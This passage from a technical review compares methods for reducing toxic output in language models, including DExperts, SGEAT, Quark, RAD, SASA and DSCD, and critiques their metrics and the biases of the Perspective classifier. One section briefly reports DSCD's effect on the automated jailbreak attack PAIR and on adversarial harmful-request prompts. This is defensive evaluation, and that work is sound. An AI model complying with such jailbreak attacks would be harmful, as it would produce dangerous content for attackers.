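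SGEAT removed more toxicity than DAPT at every model size, but it also raised perplexity more. In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose by about 10% with SGEAT and 1% to 2% with DAPT. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues saved the largest model at several points during training so they could hold perplexity constant. After the first epoch, SGEAT had clearly lower toxicity than DAPT at about the same perplexity.

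The largest model was the hardest to detoxify and had the largest relative rise in perplexity (25%). With adapters, its perplexity rose only 15%, its toxicity probability was 41%, and its accuracy was 63.3. Larger models were harder to detoxify, which may explain why DAPT looked better in the GPT-2 Small experiment, where it halved toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, than on GPT-2 Large, where it cut toxicity probability by less than a third.

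Toxic prompts remained a problem at every model size. SGEAT lowered toxicity probability on these prompts from 88% to 69% in the smallest model and from 88% to 80% in the largest.

Wang and colleagues checked their Perspective scores against human ratings of 19 models, including the DAPT, SGEAT and DExperts versions. For each model, they generated 25 longer continuations for each of 300 prompts and had five people rate the one that Perspective scored as most toxic. The average human and Perspective scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the models, and the human ratings confirmed that larger models are harder to detoxify. The correlation supports the ranking of the methods, but it is weaker evidence that Perspective scores individual texts accurately, since errors can cancel out in an average of 300.

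Another test used perplexity on Wikipedia sentences to check whether SGEAT affected demographic groups unevenly. After SGEAT, perplexity rose by 1.0 for text about female actors and 1.1 for text about male actors. It rose by 1.6 for text about Hispanic Americans and 1.2 for text about European Americans, but the model already had a higher perplexity on text about Hispanic Americans. The percentage increases were 10% and 9%, so SGEAT affected these two groups about equally.

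### Training and decoding on the same 1.3-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which is the most informative part of their study. Unlike the original DExperts, their version used the DAPT model as the expert and an anti-expert trained on 150,000 toxic web documents instead of online comments.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Accuracy | Generation cost |
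|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.57 | 59% | 10.18 | 54.3 | 1× |
| DAPT | 0.47 | 43% | 10.40 | 54.7 | 1× |
| SGEAT | 0.43 | 37% | 11.19 | 54.4 | 1× |
| Rejection, up to 4 samples | 0.45 | 39% | 10.18 | 54.3 | 4× |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 18% | 19.87 | 46.2 | 3× |
| SGEAT with rejection | 0.33 | 21% | 11.19 | 54.4 | 4× |
| SGEAT with DExperts | 0.27 | 14% | 20.21 | 44.9 | 3× |

DExperts again reduced toxicity far more than DAPT did. On the non-toxic prompts alone, it lowered toxicity probability from 51% to 11%, close to the drop from 52% to 13% in the 2021 experiment, despite the different base model and guides. This is good evidence that its effect on Perspective scores is repeatable. The result also weakens the objection that DExperts did well only because its guides learned from labelled comments, although the guides still learned from toxic text, which DAPT didn't.

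Liu and colleagues found that DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it nearly doubled perplexity and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, to slightly below that of the unmodified 126-million-parameter model. The two papers used the different kinds of perplexity described earlier. Liu and colleagues scored the text that DExperts wrote, while Wang and colleagues scored the steered model's predictions of existing text. When perplexity doubles on the second test, the model gives the correct next token half as much probability on (geometric) average. A model can write fluently and still predict existing text poorly, for example if it avoids many of the words that text contains.

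The nucleus cutoff probably matters too. Perplexity on existing text has to be measured without it, because a single discarded token in the text would make perplexity infinite, as a list of banned words did in the same study. Without the cutoff, the guides can make rare tokens far too likely, so the near-doubling of perplexity may overstate the harm to text that DExperts generates.

The drop in accuracy is more worrying for a system that must answer questions as well as continue text. But DExperts, unlike a change to the weights, is easy to switch off or weaken for low-risk requests.

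Combining SGEAT with DExperts lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.57 to 0.27, the best result in the study. Most of the reduction came from DExperts, which reached 0.31 alone, and the combination had all of DExperts' drawbacks. SGEAT with rejection looks like the better compromise. Its toxicity probability was 21%, only three percentage points higher than DExperts', and its accuracy matched the unmodified model's.

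Rejection alone did surprisingly badly here. On non-toxic prompts, it lowered toxicity probability only from 51% to 28%, while the filter of Welbl and colleagues, which also drew at most four samples, lowered it from 44% to 5%. Wang and colleagues used Perspective both to choose among the samples and to score the results, which should have favored rejection. Until someone explains the gap, their conclusion that SGEAT is more effective than rejection is doubtful.

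### The 2026 replication of DExperts

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026) re-ran DExperts on GPT-2 Small with the small guides that Liu and colleagues released. They generated one continuation per prompt for a subset of RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective rated 4.2% of the continuations from unmodified GPT-2 as toxic and 0.0% of those from DExperts.

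The replication confirms that DExperts sharply reduces toxicity scores, but not that it eliminates toxic text. The 2021 toxicity probability for the small guides, 0.118, corresponds to about one toxic continuation in 200 if every continuation is equally likely to be toxic. A test of a few hundred continuations could easily find none. The set-up also changed between the two runs. With DExperts, Surana and colleagues added a penalty on repeated tokens and lowered α from 2 to 1.5, because the original setting produced repetitive text. They didn't report perplexity, so the replication doesn't test the claim that DExperts preserves fluency. The need for a repetition penalty is weak evidence against that claim, at least for a model of this size.

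They then tried DExperts on ToxiGen, a dataset of 274,000 machine-written statements about minority groups that mostly avoid slurs and swearwords. This time 1.5% of the continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues interpret the increase as a "robustness gap" for implicit hate speech, and suggest that the anti-expert was trained on too little of it. That is plausible, but they didn't run unmodified GPT-2 on the same prompts. If GPT-2 had produced toxic text 10% of the time, DExperts would still have removed most of it. The true failure rate could also be higher than 1.5%, since Perspective often misses hostility that contains no offensive words.

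DExperts took 2.0 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 alone. This tenfold slowdown is much larger than the 2 to 3.6 times that Liu and colleagues measured. Running three models of equal size should take about three times as long as running one, so most of the slowdown beyond that probably comes from the implementation.

On ToxiGen the time rose from 2.0 seconds to 3.2. Surana and colleagues had raised the length limit from 20 tokens to 30 for this test, which alone would bring the time to about 3.0 seconds. They describe the increase as a "double penalty", meaning that DExperts needs more computation on difficult prompts and still fails. The longer limit is a more likely explanation, because DExperts does the same calculation for every token, whatever the text is about.

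### Turning decoding control into training data

Steering every token takes a lot of extra computation in a service that handles many requests. A developer can instead use steering once, to generate training data, as two recent methods do. The model trained on that data then runs at normal speed.

*UniDetox* (2025) uses contrastive decoding to generate detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL. The basic formula is the same as in the version of DExperts without a non-toxic expert, (1 + α)z − αz⁻, where z⁻ comes from a toxic version of the model. Developers then fine-tune other models on the generated text. These models don't need to share GPT-2 XL's vocabulary, because a model can learn from any text.

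Fine-tuning on the same UniDetox text, generated from GPT-2 XL with contrastive decoding, detoxified OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B without new settings for each model. It gave the best results of the methods tested on all three, while DExperts was less consistent across models. However, ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL without contrastive decoding also made the other models less toxic. Some of UniDetox's effect may therefore come from fine-tuning on fairly harmless machine-written text, as in SGEAT, rather than from contrastive decoding. Comparing UniDetox with fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 XL text is a better way to measure what contrastive decoding contributes than comparing it with an unmodified model.

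HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification) rewrites existing toxic text instead of generating new text. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, describe the following procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a dataset of hate speech. This is the toxic model.
2. Ask a Qwen2.5 base model to rewrite each hateful text so that it keeps its meaning but loses its toxicity.
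3. At each token, measure how much the two models' predictions differ. From this difference δ, compute a strength α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)), which is always between 0 and 1.
4. Find the tokens that the toxic model favours most compared with the base model, and lower their logits. A larger α means that more tokens are affected and that each loses more.
5. Generate several rewrites at different temperatures and keep the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.
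6. Fine-tune the model that needs detoxifying on the rewritten texts.

In step 3, a difference of δ = 1 gives α = 0.41, while δ = 0.1 gives α = 0.09, so the decoder changes the base model's output little when the difference is small. Gu and colleagues' regulator had a similar purpose. If step 5 weights toxicity and similarity equally, a bland rewrite with a toxicity score of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.84, while a closer rewrite with a toxicity score of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.90 and is preferred.

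A mathematical weakness of the penalty in step 4 is that its strength depends partly on an arbitrary constant in the toxic model's logits. The penalty equals α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit. Adding 10 to all of that model's logits wouldn't change its probabilities, but it would make the penalty on a token with a logit of 2.5 five times as large. In DExperts, such a constant cancels out.

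Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the rewritten texts reduced its toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18 and its expected maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.20. Shao and colleagues report that their method had the best results of those they tested, including DExperts and UniDetox, on LLaMA2-7B, OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B. They used ToxiGen prompts and the open-source classifier Detoxify, so the figures are not comparable with the Perspective scores above. Detoxify also helped choose the rewrites in step 5, so its scores may overstate the improvement, because a model can learn wording whose toxicity Detoxify underrates.

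Shao and colleagues tested HSPD by rewriting a hate-speech dataset and using it to further train four models already pretrained on ordinary web text. Used this way, HSPD is similar to DAPT and SGEAT, but with more carefully prepared text. The experiments don't test HSPD as a way to remove toxicity at its source, in the pretraining data, which is how Shao and colleagues present it. Testing that would mean rewriting the toxic part of a pretraining corpus, training a new model on the result, and comparing it with a model trained on a filtered corpus. If rewriting keeps more of the useful content than deletion does, the new model should avoid some of the loss in general ability that Welbl and colleagues found with strict filtering.

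## How does decoding control compare with RLHF and preference training?

On GPT-2 Large, reinforcement learning usually lowered toxicity scores more than controlled decoding did and kept the text more fluent. But only the reinforcement learning methods had learned from Perspective, the classifier that scored the results. Their lead was smaller when both kinds of method learned from the same classifier. Decoding control also further reduces toxicity in models already trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful output.

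### Rewarding each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared two versions of RLHF with GeDi and DExperts. Both versions trained GPT-2 Large with PPO and calculated the reward from Perspective scores. One gave a single reward for the whole text, equal to 1 minus its toxicity score. The other gave a reward after every sentence:

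reward for sentence j = toxicity of sentences 1 to j − 1, minus toxicity of sentences 1 to j

Suppose a text's toxicity score is 0.05 after one sentence, 0.60 after two and 0.55 after three. If an empty text scores 0 and each sentence's reward is the amount it lowers the score, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, which add up to −0.55. A single reward for the whole text, equal to 1 minus its final score, would be 0.45. The two totals differ by exactly 1 for any text, because the intermediate scores cancel. So if training doesn't discount later rewards, both versions favour the same texts. The sentence rewards only make learning easier, because they show which sentences raised the score.

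In the test, each method generated four continuations per prompt, each up to 48 tokens long. Toxicity in the table is the highest of the four scores, averaged over prompts.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| RLHF, one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| RLHF, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

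When RLHF used one reward per text, it barely beat DExperts on toxicity, even though it was trained using the classifier that scored the evaluation and DExperts learned only from labelled comments. RLHF preserved fluency better, raising perplexity by 23% while DExperts more than doubled it. Liu and colleagues had measured an increase of only 27% for DExperts, so the fluency lost to decoding depends heavily on the set-up.

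Sentence rewards cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for the single reward, and took fewer training steps, but they require more queries to Perspective. Since both versions have essentially the same goal, the model with the single reward was probably still far from reaching it. A single RLHF run is therefore a poor guide to what RLHF can achieve.

### Quark, PPO and the decoding methods

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) also used Perspective as the reward in *Quark*. They trained GPT-2 Large on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, once with Quark and once with PPO. They tested both models on the 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the DExperts study and on WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts for short stories.

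| Method | Toxicity probability, web prompts | Toxicity probability, story prompts | Perplexity, web prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.610 | 11.31 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.050 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.156 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.048 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.018 | 12.47 |

The perplexity column makes the decoding methods look worse than they are because the figures for GeDi and DExperts come from the 2021 study, which had a much higher baseline. The RAD paper's comparison has the same problem. Relative to their own baselines, DExperts raised perplexity by 27% and PPO by 26%. Only Quark was clearly better, with an increase of 10%.

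On web prompts, human raters judged Quark's continuations less toxic than those of DExperts in 14% of comparisons and more toxic in 10%. Against GeDi, the figures were 15% and 6%. Raters also found Quark more fluent than either. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative, but on web prompts it tied with both PPO and DAPT, judged less toxic in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in 12%.

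Raters compared single continuations, as in the DExperts study, which may explain the tie with DAPT even though DAPT's toxicity probability was ten times Quark's (0.360 versus 0.035). If all continuations were equally likely to be toxic, only about 1.8% of DAPT's and 0.1% of Quark's would be toxic.

### How the year of scoring changes the ranking

Perspective changed enough between these experiments to reverse a ranking. When Deng and Raffel re-scored the DExperts outputs in 2023, their toxicity probability was 0.021 instead of 0.128. Quark's 0.035, from 2022, is much lower than the old DExperts figure but higher than the new one.

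Neither comparison is fair, since Quark's scores would probably have changed too. Scaling all the old scores down would not fix this, because *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* found that newer versions of Perspective lowered scores by different amounts for different methods. DAPT improved relative to the others, while UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, fell behind.

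The same problem affects the comparison of RAD with Quark and PPO. Deng and Raffel scored RAD in 2023 but kept the 2022 figures for the trained models. They reasoned that those models were trained with the older version of Perspective and would have turned out differently if trained with the new one.

| Method | Year of scoring | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
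| PPO | 2022 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 2022 | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 30 | 2023 | 0.211 | 0.026 | 12.69 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 100 | 2023 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 |

The table can't show whether RAD or Quark removes more toxicity. RAD looks about equal to Quark at β = 30 and clearly better on toxicity at β = 100, but re-scoring could change that comparison. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236 when the 2023 study re-scored it, only months after publication. If Quark's fell by the same proportion, it would be about 0.14, slightly below RAD's 0.148. In RAD's favour, its reward model was trained on labelled comments rather than on Perspective scores.

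Deng and Raffel's sentiment experiment used a fixed, publicly available classifier, which avoids the problem of changing scores. After negative prompts, Quark produced positive text 46.6% of the time, with a perplexity of 14.5. RAD reached 48.4%, but with a perplexity of 19.2. RAD had more difficulty steering towards negative text. After positive prompts, 27.5% of Quark's continuations were still positive, with a perplexity of 14.7. RAD's best result was 28.8%, with a perplexity of 40.1.

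Unlike RAD, Quark was trained with the classifier that scored this test, which may explain part of Quark's lead. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because RAD's perplexity is almost three times Quark's.

### When both sides learn from the same classifier

A 2024 experiment by Meng and colleagues is fairer in this respect, because every method learned from the classifier that later scored it. They compared their own fine-tuning method with reinforcement learning and NADO, a controlled decoding method.

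NADO works much like FUDGE, but its auxiliary model is trained on text generated by the base model, so it predicts how the base model tends to finish its sentences.

The fine-tuning method trains the language model towards a target estimated with NADO and updates the estimate as the model changes. Meng and colleagues ran it for five rounds. All methods used the same 50,000 prompts per dataset.

On RealToxicityPrompts, the decoding method NADO reduced Llama-7B's average toxicity from 0.315 to 0.289, while reinforcement learning reduced it to 0.269 and iterative fine-tuning to 0.259. On ToxiGen, NADO reduced the share of toxic outputs from 23.0% to 14.4%, reinforcement learning to 12.3% and iterative fine-tuning to 11.0%. Both training methods did better than NADO on both datasets, though by much less than in the Quark comparison.

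Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement over NADO to estimating the target repeatedly. NADO estimates it once, from the original model, and any error in that estimate directly affects the output. In iterative fine-tuning, the model moves closer to the target each round, which makes the next estimate more accurate.

A further test measured how much general ability models lost under each method, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and a score for everyday commonsense reasoning. The researchers trained on an even mix of ToxiGen and Wikipedia text. They also tested a version of their method with a preserving term, a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original on the Wikipedia text.

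| Method | Llama-7B: toxic outputs | Llama-7B: MMLU | Llama-7B: reasoning | Falcon-7B: toxic outputs | Falcon-7B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 23.0% | 35.1 | 75.6 | 14.0% | 76.1 |
| NADO decoding | 16.8% | 31.1 | 71.4 | 7.3% | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6 | 73.2 | 9.8% | 74.4 |
| Iterative fine-tuning | 13.6% | 30.4 | 71.9 | 7.1% | 71.8 |
| With preserving term | 14.2% | 33.9 | 73.6 | 7.3% | 74.5 |

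On Falcon, NADO removed as much toxicity as the full fine-tuning method and more than reinforcement learning, but it lowered the reasoning score by 3.6 points, compared with 1.6 for fine-tuning with the preserving term. On Llama, NADO removed the least toxicity of the four methods and had the lowest reasoning score.

Without the preserving term, iterative fine-tuning did about as much damage as NADO, so the better reasoning scores come mainly from that term, not from training itself. Decoding control could do something similar by steering only when the text is at risk of becoming toxic, as Gu and colleagues' regulator does, but this experiment didn't test that.

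Training can also teach a model to recognize toxic text without making it produce more. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled comments made Llama-7B better at classifying toxicity but raised the average toxicity of its own text from 0.315 to 0.344. With Meng and colleagues' control added, the average fell to 0.288, and the model classified comments almost as well.

Meng and colleagues also argue that, when a classifier already defines what counts as toxic, using its score as a reward is much more effective than training on preference pairs. This is plausible, since a pair shows which text is better but not by how much. But their main comparison doesn't include DPO, so it provides no direct evidence for this claim.

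*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contribute to a model's behaviour, to find toxic examples and suppress their effect during training. The paper reports that this reduced toxicity more than recent alignment strategies did, while the model stayed about as useful.

### SASA on an already aligned model

Most developers now start from a model that has already had some alignment training, so it matters in practice whether decoding control can reduce toxicity further. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, tested this with SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), which needs no guide model or separate reward model because it detects toxicity from the language model's own hidden states.

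To prepare SASA, the researchers ran the language model on 2 million labelled comments and kept the hidden state at the last token of each. They averaged these states separately for non-toxic comments (μ₁) and toxic ones (μ₂), and computed a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the states vary within the two groups. These values define a boundary between the groups:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

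margin of a text = wᵀ(g − b)/‖w‖

Here g is the text's hidden state. The margin is the distance from g to the boundary, positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side. SASA calculates the boundary directly from averages and covariances, so it needs no gradient-based training.

During generation, SASA computes the margin of the text with each candidate token added. A softmax turns these margins into shares that add up to 1, and SASA adds β times each token's share to that token's logit. The table applies this to the earlier example, "Everyone says the new manager is", with invented margins and β = 10.

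| Next token | Logit | Margin | Share | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.03 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| friendly | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 7.54 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| young | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 4.66 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

"Young" is on the non-toxic side, but it loses most of its probability because all the tokens share a fixed total. With hundreds of candidates, most tokens get a tiny share, which may be why Ko and colleagues used values of β up to 500.

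RAD adds its reward scores to the logits in the same way. Ko and colleagues prove that, for one token at a time, this rule gives the best possible trade-off between the average share and KL divergence from the original model. Since SASA scores the text so far and not its likely ending, it can still steer too late, as in the earlier two-token example.

The main test used the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that reliably led several older models to write toxic text. Saglam and Kalogerias put the number of these prompts at 1,199. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt.

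| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, unmodified | With SASA | Toxicity probability, unmodified | With SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.870 | 0.426 | 0.974 | 0.447 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.234 | 0.892 | 0.171 |

Llama-2-7B is a base model without alignment training, while the Instruct model has been trained to follow instructions. The aligned Instruct model still wrote something toxic for 89% of these prompts, so SASA had plenty of toxic output to remove. That figure doesn't measure how often an assistant insults users, because the prompts were chosen for their difficulty, the model had 25 attempts at each, and it was continuing a text instead of replying to a person.

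SASA reduced toxicity probability by 81% in the aligned model and by 54% in the base model. Ko and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes the hidden states more informative about toxicity. But the two models also differ in size and generation, which could also explain the gap. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction training would remove those differences.

SASA, which the paper presents as an improvement over RAD, outperforms it only for some models and prompts. The next table compares the two methods at nearly equal perplexity.

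| Model and prompts | RAD: maximum toxicity | RAD: perplexity | SASA: maximum toxicity | SASA: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic | 0.114 | 10.05 | 0.191 | 10.16 |
| Llama-2-7B, challenging | 0.481 | 7.33 | 0.426 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, challenging | 0.408 | 7.40 | 0.283 | 7.39 |

RAD did clearly better on GPT-2 Large, and SASA did on the aligned Llama model. A vocabulary mismatch may be one reason. If RAD used its original GPT-2 Small reward model throughout, that model would share its tokens with GPT-2 Large but not with Llama. Deng and Raffel had already suspected that this mismatch distorted RAD's scores.

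SASA is also fairly fast. GPT-2 Large took 2.1 hours to generate a set of texts without steering, 2.9 with SASA and 5.5 with RAD. For Llama-2-7B, the times were 2.9, 3.1 and 5.6 hours. Ko and colleagues measured RAD without the caching that normally speeds it up, so its disadvantage should be smaller in practice.

Adding a list of 403 banned words to SASA on Llama-2-7B lowered expected maximum toxicity further, from 0.426 to 0.178. But it also raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7, so the combination is hard to recommend when fluency matters.

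### How DSCD contrasts the model's own layers

DSCD (detoxification with self-constrained decoding) also works without a second model. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, rely on the fact that each layer of a transformer has its own hidden state. If the program passes a middle layer's state directly to the output step, it gets the next-token probabilities that the model would have produced had it stopped there. DSCD combines four of these distributions:

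- The output layer (E) gives the model's normal prediction.
- The toxic layer (T) is the one whose hidden states differ most between a safe and an unsafe answer.
- The safety layer (S) is the one whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's.
- The hallucination layer (H) is the one whose predictions differ most from the output layer's.

From these, DSCD computes

q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T

new probability ∝ q_E / q_B

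Here q is a layer's probability for a token, and q_B is meant to be high for toxic tokens. DSCD considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely token, which excludes nonsensical ones. The table shows the calculation with invented values.

| Next token | q_E | q_H | q_S | q_T | q_B | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
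| friendly | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| young | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The division resembles the anti-expert in DExperts, except that the contrast comes from inside the model. Taken literally, the formula fails when q_S is larger than q_H + q_T, because q_B is then negative and the new probability makes no sense. An implementation needs an extra rule for such tokens.

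DSCD has two modes. The more precise mode locates the toxic layer for each request by comparing a safe answer with an unsafe one. The faster mode uses a fixed toxic layer for each model, such as layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Only the faster mode is practical for a live service, because it needs nothing beyond the user's request.

### DSCD compared with DPO

Dong and colleagues compared DSCD, in its faster mode, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on SafeEdit, a dataset of adversarial requests for harmful content. SafeEdit tests for more than toxicity, since an answer can be dangerous without being rude. A classifier judged whether each answer was safe. The table gives the average of five safety scores and a fluency score based on n-grams. Higher is better for both.

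| Method | Llama-2-7B uncensored: safe | Fluency | Qwen2-7B-Instruct: safe | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.0% | 6.85 | 42.1% | 7.82 |
| Fine-tuning | 71.8% | 4.29 | 56.4% | 7.39 |
| DPO | 56.4% | 6.99 | 50.8% | 7.68 |
| DSCD | 49.7% | 6.42 | 57.8% | 7.00 |
| Fine-tuning and DSCD | 76.0% | 5.55 | 74.0% | 7.01 |
| DPO and DSCD | 60.8% | 6.97 | 58.4% | 7.21 |

(The published average for DSCD on Qwen is 56.3%, but the five scores behind it average 57.8%.)

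DPO gave safer answers than DSCD on the uncensored Llama model but less safe answers on Qwen, which had already received alignment training. The Llama result is uncertain because all five of DSCD's scores are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the researchers tested it on only 35 prompts. Each score would then have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, more than the gap between DSCD and DPO.

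Combining the methods worked better than using either alone. DSCD raised safety by 4.4 points on DPO-trained Llama, 7.6 on DPO-trained Qwen, and 17.6 on fine-tuned Qwen. Decoding control therefore seems to prevent some failures that remain after training.

How much the decoding method DSCD can reduce harmful output depends on how well the model already resists harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-chat, an aligned model, gave no harmful answers to the plain requests in AdvBench, so DSCD had nothing to improve. DSCD lowered the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak attack, from 18% to 10%.

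In one case, changing the weights was far more effective than controlling decoding. DINM, which edits the weights of the toxic layer, raised the safety of Llama-2-7B-chat from 57.5% to 95.2%, while the decoding method DSCD raised it to 62.1%. However, DINM's text was less fluent, with a score of 5.85 compared with 6.71.

Dong and colleagues say DSCD preserves fluency, but the SafeEdit results only partly support this. DSCD alone lowered the fluency score of both models in the table, while DPO left it almost unchanged.

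They also report that DSCD adds only about 2.17% to the running time of 7B models, but their own measurements vary much more:

| Model | Unmodified (seconds) | With DSCD (seconds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B uncensored, first test | 65.98 | 56.54 | −14% |
| Llama-2-7B uncensored, second test | 65.86 | 69.54 | +6% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.87 | 80.47 | +5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 74.52 | 86.51 | +16% |

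On the DPO-trained Qwen model, DSCD added 41% to generation time. Differences in answer length could explain much of this variation, because a short refusal takes less time than a long answer, regardless of the time per token. Timing the methods on answers of equal length would give a clearer figure.

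## Do lower toxicity scores mean less toxic text?

Lower scores mean less toxic text up to a point. Human raters also find that detoxified models write less toxic text on average, as their Perspective scores indicate. But once little toxicity is left, most of the remaining high scores are false alarms. Lowering the score further can make a model avoid harmless text, especially text that mentions minorities or uses their dialects.

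### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version of their model, including versions with data filtering, rejection and PPLM. At least three of the 49 raters judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Praise for a group's folk songs, for example, counted as harmless even after an insulting prompt. The researchers counted "toxic" and "very toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, then averaged the ratings. High toxicity scores are rare after detoxification, so they included extra high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to correct for this.

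Average human ratings and average Perspective scores fell together as detoxification became stronger. This is good evidence that the methods reduce toxicity, and it fits the correlation of 0.97 that Wang and colleagues found across 19 models.

Raters often disagreed about individual texts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for text from the unmodified model. Part of the disagreement came from the instructions, which didn't explain how to treat sarcasm, quoted insults or rudeness towards Nazis.

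Perspective was least reliable when it gave high scores. After strong detoxification, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were considered harmless by raters. One described a beer (0.90), and another advertised lessons in double bass and bassoon (0.95). Across individual texts, the rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.49 for the unmodified model, 0.30 after the strictest data filtering, and 0.17 with rejection added. But it was 0.59 with PPLM alone and 0.49 with all three methods, so detoxification doesn't always weaken the correlation. The evidence on false alarms is weakest for the three methods combined, because only three of the rated samples were in the highest score range.

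Many high-scoring texts mentioned minorities. Among the unmodified model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. After the strictest data filtering, the share among high-scoring continuations was 30.2%. For "muslim", it rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filtered model wrote far less text that scored above 0.5, so these shares can rise even if it didn't write more about gay people or Muslims. Some of the high scores were correct. One of the researchers checked 50 random continuations and considered 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

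### Why false alarms take over

After detoxification, most of the texts a toxicity classifier flags can be harmless, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and detoxification reduces the number of toxic texts from 500 in 10,000 to 20. The classifier would correctly flag 400 texts and wrongly flag 95 before detoxification, but correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag about 100 afterward.

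| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 500 | 20 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 400 | 16 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 95 | 100 |
| Harmless share of flagged texts | 19% | 86% |

The measured share of toxic text falls from 5.0% to 1.2%. Removing the last 20 toxic texts would lower it only to 1.0%, because the rest is harmless text that the classifier mislabels as toxic. After that, the score can improve only if the model produces less of this harmless text.

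A high score is also weaker evidence of toxicity than it looks. Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated, so that 0.9 would mean a 90% chance that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues dispute this in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026). They cite Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, which states in its documentation that the scores assume an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text. If 0.9 means a 90% chance in such a mix, it means a 50% chance when one text in ten is toxic, and about 8% when one in a hundred is.

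Perspective also misses toxic text. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) compared its decisions on chatbot output with the majority vote of three of the paper's authors. Perspective flagged 64% of the texts that were toxic by that vote, and only 53% of the texts it flagged were toxic by the same vote. The paper still treats Perspective as accurate enough for its evaluation. Perspective agreed with another classifier, ToxicBert, in 96.1% of cases, so two classifiers can agree closely even when one of them often disagrees with people.

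### How a classifier's errors reach the model

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) trace the errors to the comments used to train classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English (AAE) often mistake it for abuse. Minorities are also frequent targets of abuse, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in a large share of toxic comments. A classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

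In controlled decoding, this error becomes part of the steering signal. Suppose "gay" is four times as likely in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. GeDi's guide would give the word a posterior of 0.2, the same as "idiot" in the earlier example, and raising that to the power of 30 would almost eliminate the word. PPLM's gradient can similarly push the activations away from the word, even when the sentence is friendly.

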